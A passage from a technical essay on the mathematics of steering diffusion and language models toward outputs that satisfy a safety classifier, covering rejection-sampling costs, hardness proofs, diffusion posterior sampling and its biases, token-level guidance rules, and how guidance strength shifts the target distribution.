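Hostile prompts, by contrast, are designed to make safe answers rare. The fallback still prevents harm with a modest amount of computation, because a fixed refusal is always available. Botta and colleagues distinguish producing one acceptable text from the harder problem of sampling acceptable texts with the right probabilities, and a refusal solves only the first. If the posterior for a hostile prompt contains some helpful safe answers, the fallback rarely produces them.

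Long outputs make it hard to filter whole documents, even when the prompt isn't hostile. Suppose each sentence is safe with probability 99%, independently of the others, and one unsafe sentence makes the whole document unsafe. A 1,000-sentence document is then safe about once in 23,000 draws, so getting a safe one takes about 23,000 draws on average. If each sentence is safe with probability 99.9%, the average falls to 2.7 draws. Small differences in the model's per-sentence reliability therefore determine whether filtering whole documents is practical.

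Strict criteria have a similar effect. For a tilted distribution with rewards between 0 and 1, rejection sampling can accept a draw with probability exp((r − 1)/β). At β = 0.1, a model whose usual reward is near 0 may need about 22,000 draws. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves that better algorithms cannot avoid this kind of work in general. In the worst case, an algorithm must either look up the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples that grows with the coverage coefficient, up to a limit set by β. Coverage measures how much more likely responses are under the target than under the base model. The proof uses a case with a single high-reward response that the base model almost never gives.

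With exact values, many of these cases would take little computation. Rohatgi and colleagues consider a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, where a text is acceptable if it contains no c. Only (2/3)^100 of 100-letter texts qualify, so filtering whole texts would take about 4 × 10^17 draws to find an acceptable one. Steering by value rejects each c as soon as it appears and needs about 150 letters in total.

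The values are obvious in this example but not in real text, and estimating them by sampling is slow. Comparing 50 candidate tokens at each step of a 1,000-token answer, with 100 completions per candidate, takes five million completions. If only one completion in 10,000 is safe, most batches of 100 contain no safe completion, and the estimate is often zero for every candidate.

### Why no general shortcut exists

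Gupta and colleagues prove that no algorithm can sample every posterior quickly if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but no fast algorithm can take a typical output and find an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography depends on them.

Gupta and colleagues start from a prior over pairs (s, f(s)), where s is a random string of bits and f is a one-way function. It is easy to sample a pair by drawing s and computing f(s). Suppose a measurement then reveals only f(s). A posterior sample must contain an s that f maps to the observed value, so anyone who could sample the posterior quickly could also invert f quickly.

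In this simple version, the score itself might be hard to compute, because a diffusion model needs it at every noise level and many pairs blur together at intermediate levels. The difficulty would then lie in the prior, and the example would prove nothing about steering.

To close the loophole, Gupta and colleagues hide f(s) in fine detail. They encode each bit of s as a number close to +R or −R, which are far apart. They encode each bit of f(s) as a number drawn from a bell curve restricted to a fine grid, and the bit determines whether the grid is shifted by half a spacing. When the noise is much wider than the spacing, both grids look like the same smooth curve, and the score no longer depends on f. With less noise, a network can read s from the numbers that encode it, compute f(s) and determine which grid applies. A network of moderate size can therefore represent the score accurately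 at every noise level, and unconditional generation is fast.

Generation in this example fixes s while the noise is still high and fills in f(s) later. To produce a prescribed f(s), a sampler would have to choose the s that maps to it while the grids are still invisible. The look-ahead term contains the information needed for this choice, and extracting it amounts to inverting f.

The theorem also applies to samplers that are only roughly accurate. Even if a sampler may fail completely on a tenth of the measurements, and on the rest may be off by any distance in a tenth of its samples and by a small distance in the others, it still needs more than polynomial time. This means its running time eventually exceeds every fixed power of the problem's size. Under the stronger assumption that inverting some f on m bits takes time exponential in m, posterior sampling does too. Rejection sampling is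 then nearly optimal for these examples, because its exponent is larger than the lower bound's by a factor that grows only like log log d, where d is the number of dimensions.

The same problem arises in text. If a language model writes two large primes followed by their product, conditioning it on a particular product requires factoring that number. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse order, where the result comes before the input. For a function f that is hard to invert, an ordinary program can pick X, compute f(X) and print f(X) followed by X. An efficient model whose only memory is the text so far cannot produce such pairs from left to right, because after writing f(X) it would have to invert f.

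Even a simple condition on a text's length can have a probability that is hard to compute exactly. Pachet and Roy construct a model that writes m random bits, treats them as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula, and stops at once if the formula holds. Otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. The probability of the shorter length is then the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula, so computing it exactly means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding one. This result applies only to exact computation. If half of the assignments satisfy the formula, a few hundred samples estimate the probability well, and rejection sampling needs two draws on average.

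Zhu and Lu study how much an approximate value function helps a sampler that can draw next steps from the model and look up an estimated value for any prefix. Let ε be the largest relative mismatch between a prefix's estimate and the average estimate one step later. To come within a total variation distance of 1/3 of the target distribution in every case, the sampler's running time over T steps must grow at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With 300 steps, this expression is about 190 million for ε = 0.1 and about 7 for ε = 0.01. Learned values therefore have to become more consistent as outputs get longer, which is also true for sequential Monte Carlo methods.

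### Easy and hard quadratic rewards

No algorithm handles every reward, so it would help to know which ones are manageable. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) answers this question for rewards of the form r(x) = xᵀAx + bᵀx, where A is a matrix and b a vector. It assumes exact access to the scores of the prior.

If A is zero, the reward is linear and steering is easy for any prior with bounded outputs. The look-ahead term then has a closed form, which Moitra and colleagues believe earlier work had missed. With noise added as x_t = x_0 + σ_t z, and with s_t for the prior score, the posterior score is

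b + s_t(x_t + σ_t² b)

The sampler evaluates the prior score at a shifted point and adds a constant, b. In the toy world, the safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 give b = ½ log 3, or about 0.55. At the shifted point, 1.05, the prior score is −0.27, and adding 0.55 gives 0.28 again.

Quadratic rewards are also tractable if the matrix A is positive-definite on a small number r of directions and zero elsewhere. The Hubbard–Stratonovich transform rewrites the exponential of such a reward as a weighted average of exponentials of linear rewards. The algorithm estimates the weights of these linear rewards on a grid, draws one with probability proportional to its weight, and samples with the linear method. Because the grid has r dimensions, the running time is polynomial for fixed r but grows exponentially with r. Without a limit on r, the task is intractable under the standard conjecture that fast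 randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP.

A negative quadratic reward penalises distance from a target, as the likelihood of a noisy linear measurement does. Moitra and colleagues prove that steering with such a reward can be intractable even when the reward acts along a single direction. Their proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums, such as splitting 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 into 3 + 2 and 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. The prior assigns each number to a group at random, and the reward penalises the squared difference between the sums so heavily that, if any equal split exists, equal splits make up more than 99% of the posterior. Sampling the posterior therefore solves the problem.

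One caveat is that the matrix A contains exponentially large entries, which in imaging terms means the single measurement is extremely precise. Moitra and colleagues do not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of A, though they think one is unlikely to exist. No realistic safety classifier is that precise, so we can infer little about chatbots from this construction. It does show that the number of conditions a developer imposes is a poor guide to how hard they are to meet.

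### Ordinary prompts and hard ones

These theorems show that sampling is computationally hard for some combinations of prior and condition, but not that it is hard for a typical prompt. If the classifier runs quickly, sampling under a yes-or-no safety condition can be hard only when safe outputs are rare. For a prompt with P(safe) = 0.99, rejection sampling needs about one draw, whatever the model. In Gupta and colleagues' construction, a random draw almost never meets the condition, because it has to match the output of a one-way function on many bits.

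On ordinary prompts, drawing complete answers and filtering them is exact and takes little compute, so a more elaborate steering method needs some other advantage to be worth using. One possible advantage is that it could show text to the user as the model writes it, which filtering can't do because it must hold back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it.

Any method that draws fast and exact posterior samples on hard prompts must rely on special properties of the model or the condition. This includes sequential Monte Carlo, for which Gupta and colleagues note that polynomially many partial outputs are not enough in general. They also observe that their prior, built from a one-way function, is not a "nice" distribution, and that approximate methods seem to do a decent job in everyday use. Any explanation of this apparent success requires assumptions about the data.

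Some such assumptions are now known for imaging. In *Diffusion Models are Provably Efficient Priors for Sparse Recovery*, Lee, Xu and Chi (2026) study signals in which most coordinates are zero, with measurements that mix the coordinates thoroughly. They prove that a Langevin sampler with gradually decreasing noise reaches the correct posterior in polynomial time, up to a small error that grows with the error in the learned scores. The prior has many separate modes, so the result extends beyond smooth, single-peaked distributions. But the sampler can still be slow, because the bound on the number of steps grows with the sixth power of the number of coordinates, which is a factor of 10^18 for 1,000 coordinates.

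*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) instead proves a weaker guarantee under mild assumptions. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time and samples from a distribution close to the posterior for a slightly noisy version of the prior. This distribution also matches the true posterior locally, meaning that their scores agree. The proportions between distant modes can still be wrong, because a score describes the slope within a mode and carries little information about how much probability the mode holds. In safety steering, those proportions could be the balance between refusals and helpful answers.

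Nobody has proved a comparable result for natural language with a realistic safety criterion. Learned models add a further difficulty, which Moitra and colleagues leave open. Training keeps the errors in the scores small on average over outputs that the prior produces, but a steered sampler may often reach outputs that are rare under the prior. If the only safe answers to a hostile prompt are rare, steering has to rely on the model's scores where training does least to limit their errors.

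## Guidance that replaces an average by a point estimate

Because the exact look-ahead term is so expensive to compute, many practical methods score one guess at the outcome instead of averaging over all the possible ones. The best-known example is diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Hyungjin Chung and colleagues introduced in 2023 for reconstructing images. It makes the substitution

E[ p(y | x_0) | x_t ] ≈ p(y | E[x_0 | x_t])

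The left side is the exact look-ahead term, and the right side is the likelihood of a single image, the clean output predicted by Tweedie's formula. The diffusion network already produces this prediction at each step, so DPS only has to run the classifier on it once and differentiate the log score with respect to x_t. DPS needs no retraining and accepts any differentiable likelihood, which explains much of its popularity.

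### The Jensen gap

For a function f and a random quantity X, the Jensen gap is the difference between averaging the function and applying it to the average:

E[f(X)] − f(E[X])

The gap is zero if f is a straight line or if X is certain. Otherwise, it is roughly half the curvature of f times the variance of X, provided the variance is small. DPS is therefore most accurate late in generation, when little uncertainty about the final image remains.

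Suppose an image generator is partway through a street scene, and a long object in a man's hand is equally likely to become an umbrella or a rifle. A safety classifier scores the umbrella picture 0.99 and the rifle picture 0.01, so the look-ahead term, which averages the two, is 0.50. The predicted mean instead blends the two pictures, leaving a grey smear in the man's hand. A classifier trained on finished pictures may detect no weapon there and return 0.95. The sampler follows the gradient of this score, which is close to zero if the smear stays much the same under small changes to the noisy image. DPS then hardly steers, even though a little steering at this stage could still turn the object into an umbrella.

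In the toy world, the clean "images" −1 and +1 are safe with probabilities 0.3 and 0.9. At x_t = 0.5 with σ_t = 1, the exact guidance term is 0.32. DPS instead uses the classifier's score at the predicted mean of 0.46, and the two probabilities do not determine that score. If the scores lie on a straight line between 0.3 and 0.9, DPS also gives 0.32. If the classifier returns 0.9 for everything above −0.5, DPS gives zero. The two classifiers match on both clean images, so they define the same posterior, but DPS produces different guidance for each.

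### Gaussian approximations

An obvious improvement is to keep some of the spread around the predicted mean. Burns and Fridovich-Keil describe two methods that replace the distribution of clean images behind x_t with a Gaussian of mean m and covariance S. For a linear measurement y = Ax + noise, with noise variance σ², the average then has a closed form:

p(y | x_t) ≈ N(y; Am, σ²I + ASAᵀ)

Here N(y; ·, ·) is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance. DPS is the case S = 0. Pseudoinverse-guided diffusion models (ΠGDM) set S = r_t² I, where the scalar r_t is chosen in advance for each noise level. Tweedie moment projected diffusion (TMPD) sets S to the true covariance of the clean image given x_t.

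TMPD is exact if the prior is Gaussian and the measurement is an affine function of x_0 plus Gaussian noise, because the distribution of x_0 given x_t is then Gaussian. With the usual choice of r_t, ΠGDM is exact in the narrower case of a standard normal prior. For example, suppose x_0 is standard normal, σ_t = 1, and we measure x_0 directly with noise variance σ² = 0.25. Given x_t, x_0 has mean x_t/2 and variance 0.5, so the measurement has variance 0.75. TMPD and ΠGDM both use 0.75, while DPS uses 0.25, which makes its guidance term three times too large.

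A Gaussian fits badly when the distribution has separate modes. In the toy world at x_t = 0.5, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance puts about 38% of its probability between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no clean images. To see how this affects steering, suppose someone measures the clean number with noise of size 0.1 and reads +1, which practically rules out −1. The guidance terms at two noisy states are as follows.

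| Noisy state | Exact | DPS | ΠGDM | TMPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ_t = 1, x_t = −0.5 | 1.46 | 115 | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| σ_t = 0.5, x_t = −1 | 8.0 | 1.07 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At the first state, either clean value is still plausible. DPS pushes 79 times too hard because it treats the predicted mean of −0.46 as certain, and that value is nearly 15 noise widths from the measurement. At the second state, the sample has almost settled on −1. The exact term still pushes strongly towards +1, the only value that fits the measurement. All three approximations push weakly because they depend on x_t only through the predicted mean, which hardly moves when x_t changes a little. A sample that has drifted to the wrong mode therefore tends to stay there.

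A safety classifier is nonlinear, so the closed form does not apply. Loss-guided diffusion, a related method, draws samples from the Gaussian and averages the classifier's scores on them. In the street scene, these samples would be noisy versions of the grey smear.

### Why more computation does not remove the bias

Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference*, prove that DPS is wrong for at least one noisy state under mild conditions. The likelihood must differ between images, and it must reach its maximum at an image that can also occur as a predicted mean. Consider the noisy state whose predicted mean is exactly this best image. DPS assigns it the maximum likelihood. But Gaussian noise never rules out a clean image completely, so worse images keep some probability given x_t, and the true average is lower than the maximum. (The toy world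 with the straight-line classifier escapes the theorem because its predicted mean never quite reaches +1.)

They also give a counterexample for Gaussian approximations with a fixed spread. The prior is a mixture of two Gaussians of variance 1, centred at −μ and μ, and the likelihood is a Gaussian of variance ρ² centred at 0. At x_t = 0, symmetry puts the predicted mean at 0, where the likelihood peaks, although most clean values lie on either side of it. With μ = 4, ρ² = 0.5 and equal weights on signal and noise, the approximation overestimates the look-ahead term by a factor of 7.4. TMPD's larger variance only reduces this factor to 3.3.

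Drawing more samples from the wrong Gaussian reduces random error (variance) but not systematic error (bias). Geyfman and colleagues measured both on one test problem. As the number of samples grew, variance fell to zero for every method, but bias did so only for their own estimators.

These estimators, which they call calibrated Bayesian guidance, use samples from the actual distribution of clean images behind x_t. The simpler version draws K such images x⁽ⁱ⁾, weights each by its likelihood w_i, and averages them:

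E[x_0 | x_t, y] ≈ Σ w_i x⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σ w_i

Tweedie's formula then converts the average into the posterior score. In the toy world at x_t = 0.5, the weighted average tends to 0.78 as K grows, and (0.78 − 0.5)/1 gives the correct score of 0.28. The classifier evaluates only finished images, and the method doesn't need its gradient.

Drawing K images at each of N noise levels by ordinary diffusion takes about KN²/2 network evaluations. For N = 100 and K = 512, that is 2.5 million, compared with 100 for DPS. Geyfman and colleagues reduce this to about KN with a second network that turns a noisy image into a clean one in a single step. They predict a clean image, add fresh noise to it K times, and use the second network to clean each noisy copy. This is not guaranteed to produce the right distribution, but in their tests it worked as well as full diffusion.

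The comparison used five inference problems that come with reference samples from the true posterior. Each method's score is the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell its samples from the reference samples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weighted average had a mean score of 0.527, compared with 0.803 for DPS and 0.750 for loss-guided diffusion. On one problem, DPS scored 0.998. The priors in these problems have known formulas, so poorly trained networks cannot explain the difference.

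The results on reconstructing black hole images from radio-telescope data are less one-sided. DPS reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 25.86 decibels in 24 seconds per image. The new method reached 25.36 in 48 seconds with K = 128, 26.10 in about three minutes with K = 512, and 27.08 in about six hours with K = 65,536. DPS was therefore the better choice when time was short. However, PSNR measures closeness to one reference image, which is weak evidence of calibration, so the comparison with true posterior samples is the more relevant test here.

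Guidance that is correct in the limit of many samples can also be far from correct with the number used in practice. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, analyse guidance that averages exp(λr) over k sampled outcomes and follows the gradient of the logarithm of that average, where λ = 1/β. In their example, the prior is Gaussian and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. When λ times the prior variance equals 1, exact steering moves the mean 67% of the way to the target and keeps 33% of the variance. With k = 1, the approximation moves the mean 108% of the way and keeps 14% of the variance. Adding samples shifts the outputs by a distance that grows at most like √(log k), so going from 10 samples to 1,000 may change little.

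This gradient method fails for a yes-or-no reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a prior with two equal modes and a reward that penalises everything below zero by a fixed amount. The reward is flat on both sides of the step, so its gradient is zero and guidance has no effect. Half the samples end up in the wrong mode, whatever the size of the penalty or of k. The weighted average of Geyfman and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses the likelihood as a weight. Steering with a thresholded safety label therefore requires a method of that kind.

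Like other estimates from samples, the weighted average fails when acceptable outputs are rare, because most batches then contain none. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Langevin dynamics to sample clean images conditioned on the measurement. It proves a bound on the distance to the posterior that holds even when the posterior has several modes. The bound gets worse with errors in the learned prior score and with greater mismatch between prior and likelihood, so hostile prompts remain difficult.

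### What DPS samples instead of the posterior

Porteous and colleagues derive an exact formula for the distribution that DPS produces and use it to show that errors in individual steps do not, in general, cancel out by the end of generation.

They start from the distributions that DPS appears to follow. At noise level t, this is the prior distribution of noisy images multiplied by exp(R(x̂_t)), where R is the log-likelihood and x̂_t is the predicted clean image. At high noise, this is close to pure Gaussian noise, where the sampler starts. At zero noise, the predicted image is the image itself, so the distribution is exactly the posterior. The distributions at both ends are therefore correct, but this does not establish that DPS samples correctly.

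The trouble lies in between. A sampler that follows the scores of these distributions moves probability from place to place, but staying on the path would also require creating probability in some regions and deleting it in others. The exact look-ahead term gives the only path for which moving probability around is enough. For DPS, the missing creation and deletion accumulate into a weight ω:

posterior(x) = ω(x) · DPS(x)

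1/ω(x) ≈ constant × E[ exp( ∫ c(t, X_t) dt ) | X_0 = x ]

The average is over random ways of adding noise to x, and the approximation is accurate if the noising runs long enough. Apart from a part that does not depend on the image, the rate c is

c = −[ tr(Σ D²R Σ) + ‖Σ ∇R‖² ] / (eᵗ − e⁻ᵗ)²

Σ is the covariance of the clean image given the noisy one, and ∇R and D²R are the first and second derivatives of the log-likelihood at the predicted image. If the noisy image fully determined the clean one, Σ would be zero and the bias would disappear. DPS produces too many samples where the integral of c is large.

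Suppose the measurement is linear with Gaussian noise, and let α be its precision, which is 1 divided by the noise variance. The formula then implies that DPS behaves approximately like an exact sampler that uses the precision α + 2α²K(x), where K(x) is never negative. DPS therefore treats the measurement as less noisy than it is, especially in directions along which realistic images can vary.

Porteous and colleagues test this on a two-dimensional prior with two modes, one above and one below a horizontal line. The measured vertical coordinate is zero, with a noise variance of 2.5. They choose the prior weights, 19.1% and 80.9%, so that the two modes have equal probability in the posterior. Of 100,000 exact posterior samples, 50.1% fall in the upper mode, compared with 99.07% of 100,000 DPS samples. The formula predicts 99.05% for DPS.

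The sampler used the exact prior score and 1,000 steps, so the error comes from the point estimate, not from a network. The upper mode gets too large a share of the samples because its posterior centre lies 3.4 units from the measured line, compared with 4.9 for the lower one, and the point estimate penalises distance too heavily by exaggerating the measurement's precision. An exact sampler would produce the same split if the measurement were about 2.8 times as precise. Within each mode, the samples also lie too close to the line.

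A safety classifier is not a linear measurement, and for other likelihoods the rate c could have either sign. But if DPS exaggerated a classifier's evidence to the same degree, it would raise every probability of being safe to the power 2.8. In the household cleaner example, the borderline answer's probability would fall from 24% to 12% and the refusal's would rise from 13% to 17%. The outputs would look safer than samples from the posterior, but they would include fewer acceptable answers about which the classifier was unsure.

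Weighting DPS samples by ω would recover the posterior, and methods that track many partial outputs use weights in a similar way. The STSL sampler instead pushes samples towards states where the clean image is less uncertain. Porteous and colleagues attribute its better results to the smaller variation in c. If the push is too strong, it introduces its own bias.

### Wrong weights and invented modes

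To find out when during sampling these methods go wrong, Burns and Fridovich-Keil approximated the correct posterior at every noise level by replacing the prior with a finite set of examples drawn from it. Given a noisy image, each example is weighted by how plausibly it could have produced that image. The look-ahead term is then a weighted sum of the examples' likelihoods, even when the measurement is nonlinear. With 4,096 examples, this reference was much closer to the true posterior than any of the samplers at moderate and high noise, but it becomes less accurate as the noise approaches zero.

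They compared it with ΠGDM, TMPD and two versions of DPS. The first, σ-DPS, uses the known noise level of the measurement. The second, ζ-DPS, the version common in practice, divides the guidance by the current mismatch with the measurement and multiplies the result by a hand-tuned constant ζ. All four samplers had the exact prior score.

In the linear tests, the prior has several modes, but the measurement is precise enough to leave only one in the posterior. ΠGDM and TMPD still produced plausible-looking samples from other modes of the prior, which contradict the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil attribute this to overestimated spread, which lets samples move so far from the right mode that the prior dominates. DPS had the right mean near the end of sampling, but the wrong mean at intermediate noise levels and the wrong variance throughout.

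The two Gaussian methods cannot handle nonlinear measurements in closed form, so those tests included only the DPS versions. σ-DPS often missed modes of the posterior, sampled from modes that were not in it, or gave the right modes the wrong weights. Tuning ζ corrected some of these errors. In other tests no value of ζ helped, and ζ-DPS produced either realistic outputs that contradicted the measurement or outputs that fitted the measurement but were impossible under the prior. When ζ was too large, all samples sometimes collapsed onto a single mode, which in some cases was not in the posterior.

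The test problems are small enough to plot on a grid, so we cannot infer from them how often large image generators fail in this way. They do show that failure does not require a badly trained network, a nonlinear measurement or a posterior with several modes, all of which are popular explanations. For safety steering, the two kinds of error call for different precautions. A filter on finished outputs can catch samples from an unsafe mode that steering failed to exclude, but it cannot recover a safe mode that the sampler never visits.

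### The token rule

Nobody can average two sentences into a blurred one, so in language models the point estimate enters through the reward. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a scorer to predict the expected reward V of a prefix if the unsteered model completes it. At each step they multiply the probability of every candidate token by exp(λV), where V belongs to the prefix with that token added. The tilted distribution requires the average of exp(λr) instead. If the reward is 1 for a safe text and 0 for an unsafe one, V is the value of the prefix, and the two factors are

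exact: (1 − V) · 1 + V · e^λ = 1 + V(e^λ − 1)

token rule: e^(λV)

For λ = 5 they compare as follows.

| Value V | Exact factor | Token rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 74.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.9 | 133.7 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 148.4 | 148.4 |

The token rule's factor matches the exact factor for prefixes whose outcome is certain and is too small for all others. Because the probabilities are rescaled at each step, only the ratios between factors matter. The token rule therefore over-favours prefixes that are certain to end safely or certain to end unsafely, relative to those whose outcome is uncertain. The error is largest at V ≈ 0.19, where the token rule's factor is 11 times too small.

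Among mostly safe prefixes, the token rule separates the candidates too strongly. In the earlier example of tokens A and B, with values of 0.9 and 0.3, it picks A 95% of the time instead of 75%. Among mostly unsafe prefixes, the rule can separate the candidates too weakly. On a hostile prompt, a token that gives a 1% chance of a safe answer should become 2.5 times as likely relative to a hopeless one, but the rule raises its relative probability by only 5%.

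Increasing λ does not help. As λ grows, the exact factor becomes proportional to V, which gives hard conditioning, but the token rule concentrates on the single token with the highest value.

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the token rule favors the wrong branch. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. The right branch earns 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.05. At λ = 10, with equally likely branches, the token rule goes right 38% of the time, while exact steering does so 99.8% of the time. In the limit of large λ, the token rule always goes left and earns 0.1.

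Zhou and colleagues also trained a scorer for the exact factor and tested it on mathematics problems, with a correct answer as the reward. On grade-school problems, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 69.1% to 78.4% with the exact factor and to 77.8% with the token rule. The KL divergence from the unsteered model was 2.65 for the exact factor and 6.39 for the token rule. On competition problems with Llama 3.1, the exact factor raised accuracy from 43.9% to 46.7%, with a divergence of 8.7, and the token rule raised it to 45.3%, with a divergence of 26.8. The token rule thus improved accuracy slightly less and changed the model far more. The choice of factor may not explain the whole difference, because Zhou and colleagues' method also collects training data from the steered model.

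Mudgal and colleagues prove that the token rule is the unique optimum of a single-step objective, which is λ times the gain in expected reward from the next token, minus the KL divergence for that token. The gain is calculated as if the unsteered model will write everything after that token. They acknowledge that this per-step formulation is more restrictive than the usual objective for whole responses.

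The difference matters because the exact factor relies on later steering. It favours Zhou and colleagues' right branch on the assumption that the same procedure will later select the 5% of continuations that are good. If the scorer is unreliable there, or steering stops after the first few tokens, 95% of the branch's continuations receive no reward. A developer who doubts the later steps has some reason to prefer the more cautious rule, though its outputs will not follow the tilted distribution.

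In their experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues use the log-probability from a classifier as the reward. With λ = 1, the exact factor is then the average probability of a good response, and the token rule replaces it with the geometric mean. Suppose half the completions of one prefix score 0.99 and half score 0.01, while all the completions of a second prefix score 0.50. The average is 0.50 for both prefixes, but the geometric mean is about 0.10 for the first and 0.50 for the second. The token rule therefore gives the second prefix about five times the weight of the first, although the two are equally good.

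### Steering without look-ahead

Some methods apply a reward model for whole responses directly to the unfinished text, without predicting the outcome. *GenARM* (2024) criticises this as inaccurate and notes that the alternative, completing the response for every candidate token, greatly increases the computation needed for generation.

Masking is an even cruder method, which sets the probability of tokens that a filter flags as unsafe to zero and rescales the rest. Suppose openings A and B are equally likely, and the filter then blocks 90% of the continuations after A and 10% of those after B. Conditioning on passing the filter would give A a probability of 10%. Masking leaves it at 50%, because the filter blocks continuations only after the model has chosen an opening. The model therefore chooses A five times as often as it would under conditioning, and then has to continue without most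 of the text it would naturally write.

The size of this error follows from an identity in *PoEM* (2026), which combines existing models token by token to predict the result of reinforcement learning:

target(text) = stepwise(text) × (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) / Z

Each Z_t is the probability left at step t before rescaling, and Z is the corresponding total for whole texts. For masking, Z_t is the share of probability that the filter lets through. If the filter lets little through at many steps of a text, the product of the Z_t is small, and stepwise masking produces that text too often. This may not always matter, since the reward barely changed when *PoEM* reweighted its samples by the product. But its models were not hard filters, which can make some Z_t very small.

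A fixed list of banned words also ignores context. A helpful answer about dangerous cleaning products has to name bleach, and a ban on the word removes this answer along with the harmful one. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) studies a milder version, which adds a fixed correction to each token's log-probability, the same at every step. If this correction is within a distance ε of the exact one after every possible prefix, the total variation distance from the tilted distribution over T tokens is at most ε√(T/8). For 200 tokens and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5%. A ban is an infinite correction, so the bound offers no guarantee for any word that is sometimes harmless.

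## What changing the guidance strength does to the target

Developers usually multiply the guidance signal by a guidance strength γ, often well above 1, so that outputs match the label more closely. This adds an error that would remain even if the sampler used the exact look-ahead term.

### Tempering and rescaling

The distribution that developers usually have in mind is the tempered target:

p_γ(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x)^γ

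This is the tilted distribution with r = log p(y | x) and β = 1/γ. In the household cleaner example, setting γ = 3 raises the probability of the helpful answer from 62.7% to 72.2% and that of the refusal from 13.2% to 16.8%, and lowers the probability of the borderline answer from 23.8% to 10.9%.

To sample from this target, a diffusion model needs the first of the following guidance terms. Samplers with a guidance strength use the second.

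tempering: ∇ log E[ p(y | x_0)^γ | x_t ]

rescaling: γ ∇ log E[ p(y | x_0) | x_t ]

Tempering raises the likelihood of each possible outcome to the power γ and then averages, whereas rescaling averages the likelihoods first and then raises the result to the power γ. Geyfman and colleagues prove that for any positive γ other than 1, the two results differ at some noisy state unless the likelihood is constant. This again follows from Jensen's inequality. For γ above 1, the average of the powers is larger than the power of the average whenever the outcomes differ in likelihood.

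The theorem compares the averages, but a sampler uses only the gradients of their logarithms, so a mismatch by the same factor at every noisy state would not affect sampling. In the toy world, the factor varies between noisy states. With safety probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, x_t = 0.5, σ_t = 1 and γ = 3, the correct guidance term for tempering is 0.51, but rescaling gives 0.96.

Tempering is correct when the power γ is applied to each output's own weight or acceptance probability. In the weighted average of Geyfman and colleagues, this means replacing each sampled image's weight w_i with w_i^γ. A filter on finished outputs can accept each one with probability p(safe | x)^γ, which takes about 1.7 draws per accepted output on average in the cleaner example at γ = 3.

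### Yes-or-no labels

If every finished output is either safe or unsafe, p(safe | x) is always 1 or 0, so raising it to a power γ above 0 doesn't change it. The tempered target is therefore the hard posterior for every such γ. If a sampler is exact at γ = 1, any change in its output distribution at another such γ is bias.

This bias can be large. If tokens A and B each have a prior probability of 0.5, and their values are 0.9 and 0.3, exact steering picks A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, which matches how often safe answers begin with each token. Cubing the values gives 0.729 and 0.027, so the rescaled sampler picks A 96% of the time and B less than 4% of the time.

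At γ = 1 the values cancel from one token to the next, so token-by-token sampling reaches the posterior. Cubed values don't cancel, because the total weight at the first token is 0.378 and cancellation would require 0.6³, or 0.216. This mismatch lowers a text's probability at every step where the possible next tokens differ in value, so strong guidance makes safe answers less likely if their safety stays uncertain until late.

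Increasing the guidance strength γ favours refusals because they are recognisably safe from the first words. Suppose 10% of openings lead to a refusal and have value 1, while the rest begin a helpful answer and have value 0.8. Refusals make up 12% of answers under the posterior and 51% with γ = 10, even though a safe helpful answer gets the same label as a refusal.

### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

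The habit of raising γ comes from image generation. In classifier guidance, developers train a classifier on noisy images and add γ times the gradient of its log-probability to the prior score. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that γ = 1 should in principle follow the conditional distribution, but that practitioners raise γ to make images match the prompt better.

Amplification also multiplies any error in the gradient, and a classifier's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate how large that error is. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) compares classifiers whose probabilities are about equally accurate and finds substantially different guidance errors. A classifier's probabilities can be nearly correct but fluctuate rapidly from point to point, which makes its gradient wrong. Smoother classifiers have less of this error.

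Classifier-free guidance, introduced by Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, needs no separate classifier. During training, the program sometimes withholds the label, so the same network learns both the score with the label and the score without it. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the gradient of log p(y | x_t). The sampler then follows

γ ∇ log p_t(x_t | y) + (1 − γ) ∇ log p_t(x_t)

At γ = 1 this is ordinary conditional sampling, and above 1 it extrapolates away from the unconditional model. The network learned directly from noisy images, so the method uses no point estimate. But the power is still applied after averaging, and Geyfman and colleagues note that only a conditional model of the tempered distribution could give the right gradient.

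*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) works out an example in which every distribution has a formula. The unconditional distribution is a Gaussian of variance 2 centred at zero, and the conditional one has variance 1. The paper compares two standard samplers, one that adds fresh noise at each step and one that is deterministic after the initial noise. The resulting variances are as follows.

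| γ | Tempered target | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
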